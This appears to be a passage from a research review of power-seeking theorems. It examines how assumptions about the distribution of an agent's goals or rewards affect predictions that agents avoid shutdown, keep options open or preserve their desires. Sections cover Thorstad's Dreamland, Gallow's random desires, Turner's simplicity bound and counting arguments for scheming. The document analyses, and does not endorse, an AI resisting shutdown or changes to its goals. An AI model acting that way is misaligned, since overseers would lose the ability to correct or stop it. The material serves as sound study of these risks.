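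Frans and colleagues ran a more informative comparison for this question in the robot maze, keeping the method and training budget fixed and changing only the mixture of rewards. The tasks were of four types: reaching a place, moving in a given direction, following rewards from a noise generator, and following set paths.

| Training rewards | Places | Directions | Noise | Paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
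| Goals only | 66 | 7 | 24 | 8 | 26 |
| Linear only | 6 | 56 | 14 | 51 | 32 |
| Networks only | 24 | −7 | 19 | 65 | 25 |
| Linear and networks | 8 | 48 | 15 | 59 | 32 |
| Goals and networks | 52 | 5 | 20 | 59 | 34 |
| Goals and linear | 54 | 67 | 11 | 56 | 47 |
| All three | 49 | 55 | 21 | 64 | 47 |

An agent trained only on single-goal rewards learned to reach places but barely learned to keep moving in a direction, and an agent trained only on linear rewards learned the reverse. Both used the same maze and the same recordings, so the difference came from the rewards.

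In the table from Frans and colleagues, the large gain came from combining goals with linear functions. Adding networks to that combination raised the average only from 46.9 to 47.3, while the spread between training runs was about 7. Adding networks to linear functions alone made almost no difference. The table therefore supports less clearly than they suggest their conclusion that performance improves smoothly as the rewards become more diverse.

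None of these scores measures option preservation. The tasks contain no shutdown and don't ask the agent to choose before its goal is known. The agent's horizon was also short. Frans and colleagues report a discount rate of 0.88, so a reward 20 steps away counts for 8% of its value and one 50 steps away for 0.2%. Distant options would therefore have had little effect on training.

### Ollivier's priors

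Frans and colleagues admit that their mixture was somewhat ad hoc. Ollivier objects that it is unclear how much the results depend on the random networks, and instead uses distributions with as few built-in assumptions as possible. In the formulas below, ρ(s) is the share of state s in the agent's training data, and a prior is a distribution over reward functions.

The white-noise prior gives a reward function r a probability density proportional to

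exp(−½ Σ ρ(s) r(s)²).

Each state's reward is then an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s). Rarely visited states have more variable rewards, so the rewards are identically distributed only if the data cover all states equally. Scaling the variance this way lets the prior carry over to continuous spaces, because splitting a state into two halves leaves the variance of the average reward over them unchanged.

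It doesn't remove the problem of splitting when the agent can pick the better half. In the fork with equal data on A, B and C, splitting B raises the probability that going right is best from 67% to 78%. With IID rewards, the probability rises only to 75%.

The Dirichlet prior is the one that made rewards in the fork depend on the number of steps between states. Its density is proportional to

exp(−½ [E(r(sₜ) − r(sₜ₊₁))² + α Σ ρ(s) r(s)²]).

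E is the average over the transitions in the data, and the positive constant α controls how smooth the rewards are. If the data consist of an agent stepping back and forth between two states, the correlation between the two states' rewards is 1/(1 + α/2), which is 0.95 for α = 0.1 and 0.5 for α = 2.

For sparse rewards, Ollivier first considers a single goal state s*, which the prior picks with probability ρ(s*). The reward is

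r(s) = 1/ρ(s*) if s = s*, and 0 otherwise.

A rare state is therefore seldom the goal, but is worth a lot when it is. The scattered prior generalises this to k goals with random weights w₁, …, wₖ:

r(s) = cₖ Σ wᵢ/ρ(sᵢ*) over the goals i with sᵢ* = s.

If the weights are standard normal and cₖ = 1/√k, this prior approaches white noise as k grows. For every k, the rewards of different states are uncorrelated and have the same variances as under white noise. Correlation alone therefore doesn't fully describe how structured a goal is. A prior with one goal has the same correlations as a prior with a thousand, but the one-goal prior produces rewards that are zero almost everywhere, while the thousand-goal prior produces nearly white noise.

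Applying these priors to the fork shows how much the choice of prior matters, though they were not designed for it. In the table, the agent is patient and, under the single-goal prior, the goal is one of the three outcomes.

| Data on A, B and C | Right is best, white noise | Right is best, single goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 49.5%, 49.5% | 53% | 99% |
| Equal shares | 67% | 67% |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 75% | 2% |

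If A is a shutdown state that almost never appears in the data, the single-goal prior almost never makes it the goal, so going right is almost always best. Under the white-noise prior, A's reward varies so much that A is either far better or far worse than the alternatives, and going right is best only slightly more than half the time. The two priors give the same probability that going right is best when all states are equally common in the data. As A becomes rarer, that probability rises under the single-goal prior and falls under white noise.

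### Which features are worth learning

A zero-shot agent can't store a separate policy for every reward function, so it has to summarise each reward function in a few numbers. In the methods that Ollivier analyses, each number is an average of the rewards weighted by a feature φ(s), which can be any function of the state. The agent learns the features along with the policies. Limiting the agent to one feature, and so one number, allows a direct comparison of the best feature under different priors over reward functions.

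As described earlier, a patient agent that can reach every state should compare just two states under white noise, the Dirichlet prior or any other Gaussian prior, so its best feature is zero in all other states. Ollivier explains that training can produce such a feature because policies seek out states where the feature is large, and learning then makes it larger in the states they visit.

Under the single-goal prior, such a feature is nearly useless because it registers a goal only in one of its two states. The agent needs a feature with a different value in every state, such as the state's number, so that the recorded value identifies the goal.

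On a map of 100 equally common states, the two-state feature identifies 2% of single goals and the numbering identifies all of them. With white-noise rewards, the agent earns an average of 0.56 standard deviations above the mean reward using the two-state feature, but only 0.14 using the numbering, because the numbering combines all the rewards into one average that is of little use to the agent.

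Ollivier suggests mixing priors to avoid such narrow features, but says it is unclear how far this helps. The paper gives proofs and algorithms but no test scores. It shows that successor features implicitly assume white-noise rewards. This assumption may suit real tasks badly, which would help explain why successor features scored lower than Frans and colleagues' method in the earlier benchmark, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the scores to confirm this.

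Another of Ollivier's results is more relevant to option preservation. Once the agent has its summary of the reward function, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average of all reward functions with that summary, so uncertainty about the remaining details doesn't make the agent more cautious.

For example, suppose the agent in the fork knows that A is worth 0.6 and that one of B and C is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. Going left earns 0.6, while going right and guessing earns 0.5 on average, so the agent goes left. If it could find out at the junction which outcome was worth 1, going right would earn 1. Keeping options open is valuable to an uncertain agent only if it will learn more before it has to choose. POWER supplies that knowledge by giving the agent its full reward function before it acts, whereas zero-shot training assumes the agent will never learn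 more about its goal than the summary contains.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the smoothness or sparsity of rewards and measured POWER or shutdown avoidance. Harris and Suo's maze would be a good setting for a first experiment, because value iteration on its 31 cells is fast and works for any reward function.

The experimenter would draw rewards from a Gaussian process and raise the length-scale ℓ from a fraction of a cell to several times the width of the maze. For each smooth reward function, they would also test a copy with the same values shuffled randomly among the cells. Shuffling makes the distribution exchangeable, so the orbit theorems apply to it. Since both versions contain the same values, any difference in results would come from how those values are arranged.

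The results for a very short-sighted agent can be worked out in advance. The next table gives POWER for normal rewards with mean 0 and variance 1. The last column uses the perimeter rule for very smooth rewards.

| Position in the maze | Cells within one move | Independent rewards | Very smooth rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.56 | 0.40/ℓ |
| Bend in a corridor | 3 | 0.85 | 0.68/ℓ |
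| Straight corridor | 3 | 0.85 | 0.80/ℓ |
| Three-way junction | 4 | 1.03 | 0.96/ℓ |
| Crossroads | 5 | 1.16 | 1.13/ℓ |

Smoother rewards reduce POWER everywhere, but junctions still have more than corridors, and corridors more than dead ends. The ratio of a three-way junction's POWER to a dead end's rises from 1.8 with independent rewards to 2.4 with very smooth ones. Bends and straight corridors also differ in POWER when rewards are smooth, but not when they are independent. With smooth rewards, one of the two directions in a straight corridor almost always leads to a higher reward, while at a bend both may lead to lower ones.

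On irregular maps, smoother rewards should change where a patient agent's POWER is highest. Suppose a room of 10 by 10 cells opens onto a corridor 50 cells long. With independent rewards, two-thirds of the cells that might be best are in the room, so POWER is highest there. With very smooth rewards, the far end of the corridor is the best cell almost half the time, and the peak moves to near the middle of the map's length, well inside the corridor.

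Testing shutdown avoidance requires an extra cell that the agent can enter but never leave, with its own lasting reward. If all rewards are independent, entering this cell is optimal for a patient agent with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Very smooth rewards should move this probability towards 50% or zero, depending on the cell's position, as they did on the line of cells. Sampling about 2,500 reward functions would estimate each probability with a standard error of at most one percentage point. The experiment should also include goals that reward being switched on or off for its own sake.

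A further stage could train agents on each of Frans and colleagues' reward families and then offer them the same shutdown cell. The single-goal rewards penalize the agent by 1 at every step until it reaches the goal. If shutdown ended the penalties, an agent with a distant goal would do best to shut down at once. If the penalties continued, the agent would avoid shutdown whenever it could still reach its goal. The experimenter would therefore have to set the reward after shutdown in the same way for every family before comparing them.

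## Arguments over which distribution of goals to assume

Every probability calculated so far depends on a distribution of goals, and neither the theorems nor the calculations show which distribution fits real agents. Much of the criticism of the power-seeking theorems is about the choice of distribution, although critics rarely describe it in terms of correlation.

### Dreamland

Thorstad starts from Turner and colleagues' running example, in which an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room (which has two states to settle in) or shut down for good. The orbit theorems imply that, for any reward function, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour going right as favour shutdown.

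He then replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave, and it only runs harmless internal processes there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of each room (three states are enough if the agent can also stay put in each), the same theorems favour it over both rooms. The reasoning that led Turner and colleagues to expect agents to avoid shutdown would therefore also lead us to expect agents to enter Dreamland.

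Thorstad sees two replies. A defender of the theorems can accept the conclusion, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers need only teach their agents about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it gives up the counting argument. If a large network of dream states counts for no more than one state, then shutdown being a single state is little evidence about whether agents will avoid it.

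If an agent would value all dreams alike, then the dreams' rewards are highly correlated. Suppose a patient agent chooses between a Dreamland of 100 states and the two states of the right room. All rewards are normally distributed with the same mean and variance, and only the dreams' rewards are correlated with each other.

| Correlation between any two dreams | Dreamland best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
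| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 41% |
| 1 | 33% |

The number of dreams stops mattering only when the agent values them almost equally. At a correlation of 0.9 between dreams, the agent still prefers Dreamland under most goals, because the best of a hundred slightly different dreams is noticeably better than an average one.

The ten adjacent cells and four distant ones had the same structure, with the similar outcomes all in the larger branch. In the Dreamland case, perfect correlation lowers the probability that the agent enters Dreamland to 33%, the same as for a single shutdown state. Thorstad's objection therefore defeats the argument from counting states, but the agent still stays out of Dreamland two times in three because the right room offers two outcomes that it values differently. To conclude that agents avoid shutdown, one has to show that the outcomes available to a running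 agent differ in value for it, which can't be done by counting the states in a model.

### When one choice keeps every outcome of the other

Dreamland is a counterexample only because each choice offers something the other lacks. But suppose the agent's goal concerns what it computes, not where. An agent in the right room could presumably count sheep there too, so staying out of Dreamland would give it access to every dream as well as the room's own outcomes. Staying out is then at least as good as entering for every such goal. Each dream is now perfectly correlated with an outcome outside Dreamland, and this correlation removes Dreamland's advantage however many states it has.

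Turner and the commenter Ofer debated a similar case, in which a robot crossing a room can break a vase. A patient robot loses nothing in the long run by leaving the vase whole for now, because it can still break it later. This holds whatever its goal and however its rewards are correlated. Ofer objected that most goals either ignore the vase or favour breaking it, since every goal that prefers a whole vase has a counterpart that prefers a broken one. This is compatible with Turner's claim that most agents won't break the vase immediately, provided that agents wait when both choices are equally good. Waiting is strictly better only for goals that prefer the vase whole. When one choice keeps every option the other offers, the distribution of goals therefore affects only how often the choice with more options is strictly better.

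### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's other argument applies even if the outcomes are all different. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each and everything else at 0. It shuts itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and a state in one of the rooms, the agent may enter that room instead. But an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do with swapped values matters only if it could easily have ended up with them, in which case many agents trained in similar ways would have them.

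Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think a somewhat different upbringing could easily have swapped them. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of relabellings that favour a crime from one half to three quarters. Thorstad says this makes him little more likely to have criminal values.

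Whether Thorstad is right about the number of crimes depends on how a person's values might have gone wrong. Suppose a person's upbringing leads him to value helping three units more than any crime on average, with a normally distributed error in each value that has a standard deviation of one unit. If only one crime is possible, the probability that he prefers it to helping is 1.7%. If a thousand crimes are possible and the errors in their values are independent, the probability that he prefers at least one of them rises to about 59%. If all the crimes share the same error, it stays at 1.7%. Shared errors are the more plausible assumption here, because a person who learns that harming people is wrong learns something about every crime. Thorstad's argument therefore also relies on correlation, in this case between the errors that remain after learning.

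The example is less convincing for shutdown, because people get a lot of instruction about robbery, while an agent may get very little about being switched off. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem avoids part of the objection by exchanging values only among states that the agent didn't visit in training. Thorstad replies that even an imperfect superintelligence would have learned enough about morality to prefer shutting itself down to disempowering humanity. To show that current systems understand such things, he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer shows that the model can recognise a bad plan, but is weak evidence of what an agent will do when such a plan would serve its goal.

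Thorstad objected in 2024 that the theorems ignore the choices designers will make. People want to know what is likely given those choices, so he argues that the theorems show at most that designers need to use some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may be hard, but he thinks that claim needs its own argument. Anyone who assumes smoothness must likewise show that training produces smooth goals.

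### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what follows if we know almost nothing about an agent's desires. He grants Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could want anything, and imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody has designed. He warns that predicting what Sia will do from a few goals we happen to think of would project human desires onto an alien mind.

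Gallow lists finitely many possible worlds and represents Sia's desires by a function D, which gives each world W a number. If P_A(W) is the probability of world W when Sia performs act A, the expected utility of A is

Σ P_A(W) D(W).

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. To sample D at random, Gallow draws the worlds' values independently, each from a distribution symmetric around the same mean, μ.

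A world in this model normally includes which act Sia chose, so two acts never lead to the same world. Gallow calls such choices grand-world decisions and prefers them because a real agent could care about the act itself. For example, an agent calculating digits of π might not want to take time away from its calculations to disempower humanity.

According to Proposition 3, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A. In the proof, the difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of deviations from μ. Each deviation has a symmetric distribution, and a weighted sum of independent symmetric variables is also symmetric.

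Independence is sufficient here but not necessary. The difference is still symmetric if flipping the sign of every deviation at once leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as it does for a Gaussian process with a constant mean. Other kinds of dependence can make the split uneven, as in the earlier example where A and B had identical distributions but A was better two times in three.

Random desires can be evenly split between any two acts without being evenly split among three or more. Gallow finds three kinds of choice that random desires tend to favour.

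### Leaving less to chance

For this result, Gallow also assumes that the values of all worlds are normal with the same variance σ². The expected utility of act A then has standard deviation

σ √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The expected utility of an act A varies most across possible goals when A leads to one world for certain. It varies less as A spreads its probability over more worlds, because good and bad worlds partly cancel out. An act whose expected utility varies widely is more often the best or the worst of several acts. According to Gallow's Proposition 4, other things equal, his hypothetical agent Sia is more likely to choose an act the less its outcome depends on chance.

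The effect is modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. If one act has a certain outcome and two others each spread their probability evenly over four worlds, the certain act is best 40% of the time. As the other two acts spread over more worlds, that figure rises toward a limit of 50%.

Independence matters more for this bias than for Proposition 3, because correlated values cancel out less. If the four worlds within each gamble have correlation 0.8 and everything else is independent, the certain act is best only 34% of the time, compared with 33% if every act were equally likely to be best. A smooth distribution of desires would therefore mostly remove the bias whenever a gamble's possible results are similar.

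Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources, technology or better cognition leaves less to chance. Improving its own mind may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't predict what it will choose afterwards. Protecting the life of a new and disruptive agent may also leave more to chance than ending it.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

The second bias favours preserving desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She gets whichever prize she now prefers if she keeps her desires, but only the world in which she has changed and receives a if she doesn't. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them.

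This choice has the same structure as the fork, so with independent values the exact probability that Sia keeps her desires is 2/3. If she cares mostly about which prize she gets, receiving prize a with her old desires and receiving it with new ones have similar values. By the fork's formulas, with normal values, a correlation of 0.9 between these two worlds raises the probability to 72%. If she cares mostly about whether her desires change, the two worlds in which she keeps them have similar values, and a correlation of 0.9 between those worlds lowers the probability from 2/3 to 55%.

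The third bias favours choices that lead to more choices. In the game where an agent takes today's prize or waits for later ones, Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first of ten days if the prizes have independent values. Gallow explains this differently for two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and most plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later, and compares today's prize with the best of the rest.

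Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards further choices isn't a bias towards survival. In each round, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play and risk death with probability 1/6. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. A resolute Sia with random desires will probably play the first round, because only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many start by playing.

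This result depends on Sia assigning different values to different ways of surviving. Suppose instead that she gives one value to every world where she survives and another to every world where she dies. If she prefers to live, she takes the safe option at once, and if she prefers to die, she keeps playing. With Gallow's symmetric distributions, each happens half the time. Perfect correlation among the values of similar endings therefore removes the bias towards roulette, but it doesn't produce a general desire to survive.

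Gallow also questions whether a bias towards more choices would lead Sia to eliminate people. People might threaten her existence, but other thinking agents also tend to force more decisions on her, so a future without them might offer her fewer choices. He adds that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

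Readers of a draft objected to how Gallow spread probability over desires. He replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and would like to hear which one they thought was right. He also admitted that he didn't know how the biases he describes combine in a realistic case, since more plans start by gaining power, but such plans often leave more to chance.

Alternatives to independent utilities are easy to name but hard to justify for a particular agent. Tarsney's random agent has symmetric but not necessarily independent utilities, while a Gaussian process gives similar outcomes similar values. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to desire, if they desire anything. Such work could support a correlated distribution as easily as an independent one.

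### Shah's caveat and simple goals

Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, raised the problem of unequal weights when he summarised the orbit theorems in 2021. He compared a local shop that sells books and video games with a supermarket that sells food, plants, cleaning supplies and tools. Each reward function that favours the shop for its books has a relabelled version that favours the supermarket for its food. But if we know that the agent likes books and cares little about food, the relabelled version is very unlikely, and we learn little from the argument.

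One response is to give simple reward functions more weight. Shah doubted that this would settle the matter, because a short program can turn any reward function that rewards giving up options into one that rewards keeping them. The program searches the environment for a suitable swap of states and applies it, so the new reward function should be only slightly more complex than the old one.

Turner turned the same idea into a theorem. Under a simplicity prior, which roughly halves a reward function's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description, he argued that

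P(keeps options) ≥ 2^−(K+c) × P(gives up options).

The proof pairs each reward function that gives up options with its exchanged version, whose description is at most K + c bits longer, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the exchange and c is a small constant for the rest of the program. Turner concluded that a simplicity prior gives non-negligible probability to power-seeking goals.

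He later corrected part of this argument. His original version assumed that finding the exchange takes the same number of bits in every environment, but the search program must also include a description of the environment, which takes additional bits. If the exchange takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is below one in 10^300. Shah's related argument about goals over whole histories also failed because of the bits needed to describe a relabelling.

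Turner replied that the bound is very loose. Many different exchanges may turn a given reward function into one that favours keeping options open, and many goals that favour keeping options open have short descriptions that don't involve an exchange. These are good reasons not to treat a tiny bound as a tiny probability, but they don't show that the probability is large.

He also pointed out that if the bound were nearly exact, exchanging the states in the prior would produce a distribution that almost always favours keeping options open. This troubled him because he saw the exchange as a way someone might misspecify a reward. However, a designer who is wrong about books will more plausibly misjudge all books together than swap the values of books and food. Errors that follow features in this way needn't produce the exchanged distribution.

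A commenter suggested that power-seeking goals should be compared with goals that match what people want. Goals that match what people want may be so complex that they are less probable than power-seeking goals under a simplicity prior, even if goals that give up options are simpler than both. Turner thought the conclusion was plausible but the argument was unfinished. He noted that the simplest reward function is probably a constant, which makes every action optimal and stays the same under any relabelling.

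### Turner's later assessment

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his 2021 post calling it practically irrelevant to alignment because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. He also called his post on histories practically irrelevant. He developed the underlying argument, that trained agents don't in general aim at reward, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. A later addition limits that post to certain training methods, including the widely used algorithm PPO.

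Turner originally defended the study of optimal policies against Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo argued that the optimal policy in the real world would be absurdly complex and require infinite computing power, so studying it teaches us little about real agents. Turner replied that an optimal agent is a useful simplification. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring this point was a serious error. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about utility functions that an agent uses internally to plan.

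In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner criticised counting arguments more broadly and described himself as an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers on them. One argument he criticised is that training will probably produce scheming AI systems because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour.

Another critique of that argument describes a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost all functions that give the right answers for those 992 pairs fail on the rest. Anyone judging by a count of functions would therefore expect the network only to memorise its examples, but it did well on new problems.

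A uniform count of functions treats the answers to different addition problems as independent, just as IID rewards treat the values of different states as independent. Each new answer would then have only a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right, because there are 19,999 possible sums. The network does far better because its training links the answers to related problems. This is a strong reason to doubt that independence is a good model of what networks learn. But it doesn't show that the links favour safe behaviour, since a network can generalise reliably from training to an unwanted goal.

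A commenter on Turner's essay replied that people known for making counting arguments don't endorse counting functions. One of them, Evan Hubinger, said he counted the settings of a network's parameters instead. Such a count gives more weight to functions that many settings produce, so it can account for correlation between related inputs. Turner objected that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to carry out the count.

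His reasons for disowning the theorems don't settle the question of correlation. If an agent's goal isn't its reward function, a modeller can treat R as the goal the agent actually learned. The theorems on optimal choice then apply to the extent that the agent pursues that goal well, but the modeller still needs a distribution over learned goals, and Thorstad's doubts about exchanged values apply to that distribution too.

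### Ignorance about goals and knowledge of resemblance

A symmetric distribution is an attractive way to express ignorance, because a modeller who has no information that distinguishes two outcomes has no reason to expect one to have a higher reward than the other. Turner and colleagues also showed that a modeller can always choose a distribution that gives the desired answer, and treating all outcomes alike prevents this.

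However, a modeller who doesn't know what an agent wants can still know which outcomes resemble each other. Someone with no idea whether Sia likes counting sheep can be fairly sure that she values counting 1,000 sheep about as much as counting 1,001. Assuming full symmetry leaves out this knowledge. It also makes the result depend on how finely the modeller divides the world into outcomes, and not knowing Sia's goals gives no reason to prefer one division over another.

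The best defence of symmetry is that people may be wrong about which outcomes an agent treats as alike. A hundred dreams that look similar to a human may be very different to an agent that cares about the exact digits it computes. Turner and Ofer's debate about logs showed how much can depend on such details. A modeller who can't tell which outcomes the agent groups together can average over all possible groupings, which restores exchangeability, as it did in the two-room example.

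Defenders of structured distributions can reply that modellers are rarely that ignorant. Training data, tests and the agent's own behaviour give evidence about what the agent treats as alike, as Brown and Young's maze experiments showed. Structure also doesn't always weaken the case for expecting power-seeking. Shah argued that an explicitly represented utility function must be fairly simple, and that simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. Turner suggested something similar about rewards that add up over time, because they often give an agent a continuing source of reward and a reason to protect it.

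Reward structure can matter even when a modeller is uncertain about it. Suppose a modeller is 90% confident that the agent values all 100 dreams alike, and assigns the other 10% to every state's reward being independent. Dreamland is then best with probability 0.9 × 33% + 0.1 × 98%, or about 40%. If the modeller is only 50% confident that the agent values the dreams alike, the probability rises to about 66%.
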